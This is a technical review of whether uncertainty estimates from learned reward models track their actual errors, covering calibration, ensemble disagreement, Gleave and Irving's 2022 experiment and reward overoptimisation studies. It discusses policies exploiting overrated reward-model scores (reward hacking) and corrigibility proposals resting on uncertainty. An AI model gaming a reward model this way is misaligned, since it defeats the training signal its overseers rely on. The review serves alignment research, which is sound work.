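# Whether uncertainty estimates from learned reward models track their actual errors

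## Reward models, their errors and the ways of measuring uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. The trained model then scores responses in place of human annotators, who could not score millions of them. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

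Reward models make mistakes, so researchers have built versions that also estimate how far off each score may be. Some train several reward models (an ensemble) and measure how much they disagree, some use Bayesian methods that keep a range of plausible parameter values for a single network, and some ask a panel of judges. Experiments are needed to determine whether these estimates are actually larger where the scores are wrong.

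Whether uncertainty estimates track reward models' errors matters in practice because researchers already use these estimates to discount doubtful scores during training. It also matters for some proposals in which an AI system accepts correction, or lets people switch it off, because it is unsure what they want. If the system's uncertainty stayed low when it was wrong about what people wanted, it would not have that reason to defer when it needed correction.

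### Learning a score from comparisons

Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, so the training data consist of comparisons. Each item contains a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a person or a carefully prompted language model; *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists both as usual sources of labels.

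Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption. Nearly everyone borrows it from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Every response has a hidden strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between them. For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a scoring function r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

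The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of 1.39 points gives 80%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The network is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number at the end of the response. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

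loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The loss is largest when the network gives the rejected response a high chance of winning. It is 0.22 if the network gave the chosen response an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it gave 20%.

This recipe uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. That is harmless in a single reward model, but it can make an ensemble's uncertainty estimates misleading. Two members could agree on every comparison and still score the same response 1 and 11, and the spread would wrongly suggest uncertainty. In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of ensembles, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

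The label also doesn't record how widely people agree. A pair on which 51% of people would favour one response can get the same label as a pair on which 99% would, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) attributes worse calibration to this loss of information. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response isn't necessarily correct either, because both responses may be wrong and the annotator has picked the less bad one.

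Finally, the standard recipe produces a score without an estimate of its uncertainty. The probability in the Bradley-Terry formula is the chance that an annotator would pick one response over another, and it doesn't measure how precisely the data determine the scores used to calculate it.

### From scores to behaviour

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. In best-of-n, the simplest way to use a reward model, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights.

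Reinforcement learning does change the weights, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without a brake it can end in gibberish that happens to score well. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one draws responses from the new policy and averages log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the new one favours text that the old one would hardly ever produce.

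The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Researchers can therefore use KL divergence to compare how far best-of-n and reinforcement learning move from the original policy. Reinforcement learning generally moves much further.

The proxy reward is the score being optimised. Experimenters judge the outcome with a better score, the gold reward, which may come from a larger model, a checker or people. A reward model's error is the gap between its score, or the preference it predicts, and the gold score or preference. If the proxy reward rises far enough, the gold reward can level off or fall, which is called overoptimisation.

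### Thin data and divided opinion

A reward model's uncertainty can have different causes, which call for different remedies. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the standard terms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, if the training pairs never covered a field, a few thousand comparisons from that field might settle a question about it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, so more data does not reduce it. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by different chatbots, and asks which is better; readers may well disagree, however many are asked.

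A probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a predictor may output 50% for heads because the coin is known to be fair, or because the predictor cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

Ensembles can be used to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, the total variance is the variance of the members' probabilities plus the average of p(1 − p) across members. The first part measures disagreement and estimates epistemic uncertainty, while the second estimates aleatoric uncertainty. If two members both give a probability of 50%, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is disagreement. How well disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty depends on whether the members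 differ where the data leave room to differ, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

Papers also differ in where they assume the noise comes from. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, makes the common assumption that all the randomness is in the annotator's choice. The underlying reward is then a fixed function, and any uncertainty about it is epistemic. Other researchers model the reward itself as random, so the reward variance they report may reflect noise in the preferences.

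### Calibration and error tracking

A reward model that assigns 80% probability to its preferred response in each of 1,000 comparisons, and is right in 800 of them, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same in every comparison, so it can't be used to identify the 200 errors. Someone with time to check 400 of the comparisons would have to choose them at random, and could expect to find 80 of the errors.

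A second model is right just as often. In 600 comparisons it gives the response it prefers a 95% probability, and it is right in 570 of them. In the other 400 it gives 57.5%, and it is right in 230. It is also perfectly calibrated, but checking the 400 doubtful comparisons would find 170 of its 200 mistakes. Unlike the model that always reports 80%, this one has error tracking, meaning that its reported uncertainty is higher in the cases where its error is larger.

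The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into M bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that came out that way, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |frequency(Bₘ) − average prediction(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Both models in the example have an ECE of exactly zero.

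A low ECE is not hard to achieve. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real users' conversations, reports an ECE below 3% on a standard test set. The researchers used half the test data to fit two parameters that convert score margins into probabilities, and measured ECE on the other half. That step is normal and reasonable, but this kind of rescaling can correct calibration while leaving the comparisons in the same order by margin, so it adds no information about where the mistakes are.

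Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, treat the same gap formally. Their example is a cancer-risk classifier that assigns 60% to a group of people, of whom 60% do have cancer. Within the group, one subgroup might consist entirely of patients while in another only 20% are ill. The expected loss of a probabilistic prediction, they explain, splits into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

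Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases that receive the same score. Irreducible loss is the part due to aleatoric uncertainty. Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns only the calibration term. Researchers estimated a lower bound on grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks and found that grouping loss was present, notably where the test data differed from the training data.

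For error tracking a common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the test cases by reported uncertainty, ranks them again by actual error, and compares the two orders. With dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of case i, and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means the orders match, 0 means they have no overall relation, and −1 means the model is most confident where it is most wrong. The correlation is undefined for the model that always answers 80%, because identical uncertainties have no order. Gleave and Irving measured both properties in the same kind of ensemble and found that the predictions were well calibrated but the disagreement correlated only weakly with error.

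A similar pattern appears in chat models that state their confidence in words or numbers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study in guessing authors' ages, compared six such models. Average confidence differed reliably from model to model, but in five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether a given answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. These are not reward models, so the result is at most an analogy.

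Lowering a score because it is uncertain requires the uncertainty to track the score's actual error, and calibration is not enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) is unusually explicit about this requirement, listing as a formal assumption that the size of the reward's misspecification is bounded by a function of the uncertainty. Discounting uncertain scores is sensible if this assumption holds, but otherwise the discount falls on the wrong responses.

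### Deciding what counts as an error

Measuring a reward model's error requires something outside the model to compare it with, and the choice affects what a test can find. In the example of the 1,000 comparisons, annotators might split 80 to 20 on every pair. The model's probabilities would then all be exactly right, the 200 "mistakes" would be due to chance, and no method could have flagged them. Alternatively, annotators might be unanimous on each pair, choosing the model's favourite in 800 pairs and the other option in 200. The 200 would then be real errors that a better estimate might have caught. With only one label per pair, the two cases look the same.

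To measure error without label noise, Gleave and Irving trained a larger model, an "oracle", on their full set of human preferences and drew the labels for their ensemble from its predictions. This gave them the exact probability for every pair. However, the oracle is itself a reward model, so if it and the ensemble both overrate long answers, for example, the test does not detect that error.

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their reward models with a larger one, built on T5-XXL. It matched people's preferences on 79.5% of held-out summary pairs, against 71.4% for the best of the smaller sizes. On a dialogue task the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%, so the larger model was far from a gold standard. Because it had been trained on the same data as the smaller models, the researchers worried that its errors might be correlated with theirs, and they also used a separate language model that had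 not been trained on those data as a judge.

Human labels are closer to what a reward model is meant to predict, but separating error from disagreement among labellers requires many labels on each pair, which most datasets lack. Labellers also take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier team that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and got a model that copied the opening sentences. The team attributed this to labellers who, under time pressure, had favoured copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model that rewarded copying would have appeared accurate when measured against those labels.

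A program can check some answers, such as the result of a sum or code that must pass tests. It doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, and it can reveal errors that annotators and models all share. But it works only on tasks of this kind, it may pass a correct result reached by bad reasoning, and it measures correctness, whereas the reward model learned preference. If a reward model's uncertainty estimates track its errors well on arithmetic, that is only weak evidence that they do so on poems.

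### What optimisation does to the question

None of the comparisons so far had been selected by score. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning do select by score, and that changes which errors matter. Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good responses and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response is the one with the largest upward error, which averages about 1.8 points. A reward model can therefore have an average error of zero across all responses and still overrate nearly every response selected by its scores.

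During reinforcement learning, the policy's responses also become less like the pairs in the reward model's training data, which makes errors more likely. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs gave diverging scores to the output of a policy trained with one of them. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the initial policy, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors within that range, and the preference data often come from a policy other than the initial one.

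An uncertainty estimate therefore has to work on the small, unusual set of responses that the reward model overrates, and a good rank correlation over ordinary pairs does not show that it does. This is even harder when trainers include the estimate in the objective, for instance by maximising the score minus some multiple of the ensemble's disagreement. Optimisation then favours responses whose error is large relative to the disagreement about them. An error that every ensemble member makes to the same degree adds no disagreement and so incurs no penalty, which makes it the kind most likely to remain.

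## Ensembles tested against a known answer: the 2022 summarisation experiment

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement identifies errors on ordinary pairs that nobody has selected by score, a more basic question than whether it still does so under optimisation. They found that disagreement identified errors only weakly. Theirs is still the most direct test of the question.

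The experiment was motivated by the cost of human labels. The paper estimates that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each. If disagreement between ensemble members showed where a reward model lacked data, developers could pay for labels only there.

### Building the ensemble

The data came from an earlier project in which people compared machine-written summaries. Most of the documents were Reddit posts, which supplied 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons, of news summaries, served as a test on unfamiliar material.

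Every member of the ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, a small model from DeepMind's Gopher family. Gleave and Irving replaced each copy's final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a score, then fine-tuned the whole network. They tried base models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all tiny by 2026 standards.

The ensemble members differed in the random initialisation of their final layer and in their training data. For each member and each comparison, a coin flip set a weight of 2 or 0, so each member learned from its own random half of the comparisons, counted double. Any two members shared about half of their data. The researchers measured disagreement on a test pair as the variance across members in the predicted probability that the first summary would be preferred.

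These reward models were not very accurate. When trained on all the data, they agreed with the human label on 60.7% of Reddit test pairs at the smallest size and 64.8% at the largest, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was similar to that of earlier models of comparable size. But their aggregate predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

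### Choosing labels by disagreement

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Gleave and Irving hid the labels in the training set and let the 417-million-parameter model buy 4,096 of them. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one. They compared four ways of picking it:

- at random;
- by low confidence, taking the comparison with a predicted probability nearest 50%;
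- by Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward;
- by disagreement, taking the comparison with the largest variance across members.

No method did significantly better than random choice, on Reddit posts or on news articles.

They had a plausible explanation for the low-confidence result. A prediction near 50% often means that people are split, so the label is close to random and the model learns little from it. Disagreement did no better, even though it is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty and so should avoid this problem.

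This null result is weaker evidence than it may look. A model of the same size trained on all 92,858 comparisons reached only 61.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points across five training runs. Choosing the 4,096 labels well therefore had little room to improve the result, and a gain of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. Gleave and Irving also warned that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly written pairs of summaries might be more informative than any in the pool.

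The researchers considered three explanations for the failure. Disagreement might be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It might be a good estimate, but the rule that used it to choose which comparisons to label might be flawed. Or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no method could beat random choice by much. The accuracy results could not distinguish between these explanations, so they tested the uncertainty estimates directly.

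### Setting disagreement against a known error

A single human label is not enough to distinguish a model's error from ordinary disagreement among people, so Gleave and Irving treated their oracle, the reward model trained on all the human data, as the truth. If the oracle gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, for example, they drew a label that favoured that summary with 70% probability. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, using these labels instead of the human ones.

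If the oracle and the ensemble both give 55%, the error is zero whichever way the label fell. Otherwise the error is the KL divergence between the two predictions. For a choice between two summaries, with q for the oracle's probability and p for the ensemble's, one way to write it is

KL = q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If the oracle gives 80% and the ensemble 60%, this comes to 0.09. If the ensemble gives 30%, it comes to 0.53.

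Gleave and Irving computed Spearman's rank correlation between disagreement and error across the test pairs. It was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the best result they obtained. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in the ranking of the errors. Larger models did modestly better than smaller ones. Resampling the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

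So the same reward models were well calibrated, but their uncertainty estimates tracked their errors poorly. This is possible because most of the uncertainty in this task came from disagreement between people. An ensemble can learn roughly how much people disagree, and so be calibrated, without its members differing where it has more to learn.

### How low is 0.36?

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1 with actual error, so results shouldn't be judged against that standard. Uncertainty describes how large an error is likely to be, but the actual error on a given pair also depends on chance.

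Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on half of the pairs and 2 on the other half. Even an estimate that reported these standard deviations exactly would have a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the size of the error. If the standard deviations were 1 and 10, the correlation would be about 0.76. Gleave and Irving's result shows that the ensemble's disagreement on a pair gave little information about the error on that pair, which is what matters to someone who wants to discount doubtful scores. It doesn't show how far the ensemble fell short of the best possible estimate, because they did not estimate the highest correlation possible for their data.

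The increase from 0.25 to 0.36 also has a fairly simple explanation. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three members is typically off by about 100%, and one estimated from 42 members by about 22%. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from the upward trend that thousands of members might be enough, and they suggested ways of imitating such an ensemble with less computation. This looks optimistic, because most of the noise from having few members has gone by 42, and adding more members of the same kind doesn't reveal errors that they all make.

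Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were largely why active learning failed. Choosing comparisons by disagreement had worked for Christiano and colleagues in 2017, reducing the data they needed in about three quarters of their simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, so the selection rule was unlikely to be the whole problem. Gleave and Irving accepted that random choice might be hard to beat in summarisation. They proposed testing this by greedily picking the comparisons that most improve accuracy, which would estimate the best any method could do.

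### Blaming the shared pretrained model

Earlier ensembles had mostly consisted of networks trained from scratch. All the members of this one started from the same pretrained weights, and Gleave and Irving suspected that this left them too similar. They saw a trade-off in fine-tuning, which needs few labels because each network stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but which also keeps the networks close to each other for the same reason. They expected that several smaller models, each pretrained separately, might give better uncertainty estimates than one large model.

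This was a conjecture, since they did not train such an ensemble themselves; Eisenstein and colleagues tried separately pretrained members the following year. More recent support for part of it comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small language models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately, with the remaining data in different orders. They compared the disagreement between these models with that between fully independent runs. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, then

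share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

Splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement. By extrapolation, splitting with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Pairs of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays fixed, had two to four times less disagreement than pairs of fully trained networks that split at the same point.

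Reward models usually split after all of the pretraining, so they would probably be badly affected, though the formula may not apply to them. It describes models that go on predicting the next token, while reward models switch to a new task and get a new final layer, either of which might push them further apart. The finding is also about how much members disagree, whereas Gleave and Irving's complaint was that they disagreed in the wrong places. If disagreement shrank by the same factor everywhere, the rank correlation would not fall.

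The experiment also covered only one fairly narrow task, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and its oracle was itself a reward model trained on the same human comparisons. This overlap probably makes the ensemble look better than it is, because the test misses any error that the ensemble shares with the oracle. The correlation could be lower if errors were measured against human preferences directly.

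### Later ensembles on a shared base

Researchers did not follow the advice to pretrain several models, which is understandable given the cost. Many instead shared more of the network among ensemble members. *RewardUQ* lists several ensembles whose members are small heads or adapters on one language model, and remarks that most studies adopt a single method without evaluating it systematically.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, built one of the least compute-intensive ensembles. They partly trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B, added nine output layers, or heads, beside the original one, froze everything below, and trained only the ten heads further. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters.

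The heads gave quite different scores to the same response. For the preferred responses in four test sets, the variance across the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every set. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and a two-point lead raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 88%. To check that the heads did not differ merely by a constant, Banerjee and Gopalan also computed the variance of the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which was substantial too.

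Their check does not rule out differences of scale, though. A head that doubles all of another's scores would rank every pair the same way and still add to the variance. A more basic problem is that much of the variance may be left over from the random starting weights, in which case it reflects little of what the data leave uncertain. With the base frozen, each head is a logistic regression on the same features and the same data, which normally has one best solution. Ten heads trained for long enough would all approach it and give nearly the same scores, but *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), a later version of the work, reports training the heads for half a pass through the data.

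Neither version compares the variance with error. Both assume that the learned score is the true reward plus normally distributed noise, and that the variance across heads estimates the variance of that noise. The researchers could have checked this, because they used a larger reward model, based on Llama-3-8B, to judge the policies they trained. The ensemble chose correctly on 95.6% of the pairs in their easiest chat test set and on 44.5% in a harder one, which is worse than guessing. If the variance tracked error, it should have been clearly higher on the harder set, but the ranges they give are the same for both.

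In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) checked an ensemble's predictions against a known answer. They fine-tuned five preference models from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each on a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. A preference model reads both responses and outputs the probability that one beats the other, without needing to give each a single score. The oracle was the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave a single verdict on each pair. On 37,614 held-out pairs, the ensemble's average prediction was wrong 24.3% of the time.

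Disagreement carried information about these errors. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen right one with probability 0.670, where chance would be 0.5. At this error rate, that corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.25 between variance and being wrong. This isn't directly comparable to Gleave and Irving's 0.36, because whether a prediction is right or wrong is a cruder measure of error than a KL divergence, but it doesn't suggest much progress.

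A simpler signal, how close the ensemble's average prediction was to 50%, worked better than variance and raised the figure from 0.670 to 0.707. Among the tenth of pairs it ranked as most doubtful, 47.5% were errors, compared with 40.6% for variance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to variance, because a single verdict on a near-tie is partly luck and predictions near 50% are a good indicator of near-ties. Still, the average was more useful than the five-way disagreement for simply identifying which predictions to distrust.

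Formenti and colleagues also generated new pairs by training one language model to write responses that keep disagreement low and another to answer with responses that raise it. Of these pairs, 33.7% exceeded a level of disagreement that only 10% of ordinary pairs reached. But only 29.7% of these high-disagreement pairs were errors, whereas their figures imply roughly 44% for ordinary pairs above the same level. The training therefore increased disagreement but made it a less reliable sign of error. They have not yet tested whether labelling the new pairs improves the preference models.

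As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Gleave and Irving's correlation measurement on substantially larger reward models. The study closest in method is by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who ranked passages of text by how much language models disagreed and by error, measured as KL divergence from a larger reference model such as Qwen2.5-72B. For the larger models they tested, disagreement predicted error better than a single model's own uncertainty did. Those ensembles consisted mainly of separately pretrained models, and the task was next-token prediction, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement would predict error in large reward models that share a base model.

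## Penalising disagreement in simulated preference training

Disagreement that is only loosely related to error on ordinary pairs could still be useful in training, provided it is high on the responses that optimisation makes more likely. Testing this requires gold scores for far more responses than people could label. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers, and later tests of ensembles have borrowed their design.

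### How error grows as the proxy reward rises

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. A policy generated pairs of responses, and they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the resulting 100,000 comparisons. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

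The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets how quickly the gain grows, and β sets how quickly it erodes. The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start, because its slope there is infinite.

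To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, write it as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α / (2β)

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain is 1.25. But 150 samples already give a gain of 1.2, and with 22,000 samples the gain is back down to 1.2.

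Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, but it rose roughly in a straight line with d. If it rose as 1.2d in this example, the average error of the chosen responses would be

1.2d − d(1 − 0.2d) = 0.2d + 0.2d²

The proxy reward exceeds the gold reward by 0.4 at d = 1, by 1.75 where the gold reward peaks, and by 4 at d = 4, where the proxy reward is 4.8 and the gold reward is 0.8. The proxy's weights are fixed, so the gap grows because the responses it scores change.

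The 0.2d part is what one would expect from plain noise. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward brings a fixed share of a point in gold reward:

share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the share is one half, so half of the apparent gain is not real, but the gold reward never falls, however hard one optimises. Something else must cause the fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They interpret β as a measure of this failure, and β shrank steadily as proxies got larger.

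An uncertainty discount would also have no effect if the noise had the same spread on every response, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which response scores highest.

The usual KL penalty discourages all movement away from the initial policy, whether good or bad. In these experiments, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the loss that results from training on a proxy instead of the gold reward, and finds that this loss grows exponentially as the penalty is weakened.

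Performance also rises and then falls without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They used models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and took GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted their results well. Runs with loose limits on KL divergence did best after about a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

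### More comparisons and a larger gold model

The 2022 models are small by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they looked for the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192.

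That peak rose very slowly, with the square root of log M. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Growth proportional to M or to its square root fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than those percentages suggest.

Their theory gives a ceiling on the gain:

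gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the fraction of all possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so in this model the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

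On this account, a shortage of data limits optimisation, and disagreement is supposed to estimate the uncertainty that such a shortage causes. But Aouad and colleagues trained no ensembles, so their study can't show whether disagreement would have given warning. They also haven't tested the formula on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Instead of training a policy, they reweighted a fixed set of samples, which approximates the ideal result of that training.

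### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

The strongest evidence that disagreement is useful comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several proxies and combined their scores r₁ to r_k in three ways:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ rᵢ;
- the minimum, so that a response is worth only what its harshest member gives it, which they call worst-case optimisation;
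- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

In this last rule λ is the weight on disagreement, not the strength of the KL penalty.

A made-up ensemble of three shows what these rules can and cannot do. Response A is sound. Responses B and C are poor.

| Response | Members' scores | Gold score | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
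| A: all three are about right | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B: one member overrates it | 0.3, 0.6, 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | −0.87 |
| C: all three overrate it | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.50 |

If the policy produces A and B, the mean ranks B higher because one member's high score outweighs the other two members' scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A higher. If the policy produces A and C, all three rules rank C higher. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the members agree more closely on C than on A, so a heavier penalty would slightly widen C's lead.

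Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates training on human feedback. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same comparisons, covering 46,000 prompts, and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

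For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

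Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but did not remove it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then learned much less. Runs more than three times as long stayed stable with the conservative rules.

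Part of the ensemble's benefit came from not relying on a single reward model. When the researchers optimised against each member separately, some led to overoptimisation and others did not. Performance on held-out comparisons did not predict which members would lead to it, and the member that performed worst on them was among those that did not.

### Separating the penalty from the averaging

All three rules combine five reward models, and averaging five scores removes some error without using any estimate of uncertainty. The results therefore do not establish that disagreement was high where the scores were wrong.

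In best-of-n, averaging seems to account for most of the ensembles' advantage over a single reward model. Coste and colleagues counted how often the gold model scored an ensemble's pick higher than a single reward model's pick for the same prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the mean won 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%, with standard deviations of about one point across the single models. The mean's decline in average gold reward may therefore have come from a minority of prompts with very bad picks, which would lower the average without changing the win rate much.

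The variance penalty raised win rates more in reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxies, policies trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons and those trained with the penalty won 59.0%. For the largest proxies, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. The standard deviations are above three percentage points, so the sizes of these gaps are approximate, but the policies trained with the penalty won more often at both proxy sizes.

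A gap like this is evidence that disagreement is related to error. Suppose each member's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with the same spread on every response. The mean and variance of such scores are statistically independent, so the variance carries no information about whether the mean is too high, and penalising it would only add noise to the choice. If penalising disagreement works better than using the mean alone, disagreement must on average have been higher on at least some of the responses that the mean overrated. The difference may have been small, because selecting by score needs only a few badly overrated candidates to drop out at the top, and a weak signal might be enough for that.

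Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. When the policy optimised the mean reward, the variance across ensemble members grew by a factor of about 3 with clean labels and about 2.5 with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. They take this as a hint that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever member scores its outputs too high, and that the penalty prevents this.

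That is plausible, but a penalty on variance would keep variance low whether or not it tracked error. The rise in variance under the mean objective is also an average over many responses. As the policy moves away from the training data, average disagreement and average error could both rise even if disagreement did not identify the bad responses within a batch. The penalty would then act as a second constraint on the policy. The better results compared with a KL penalty alone suggest that this constraint is better targeted, though some of the advantage again comes from averaging the reward models.

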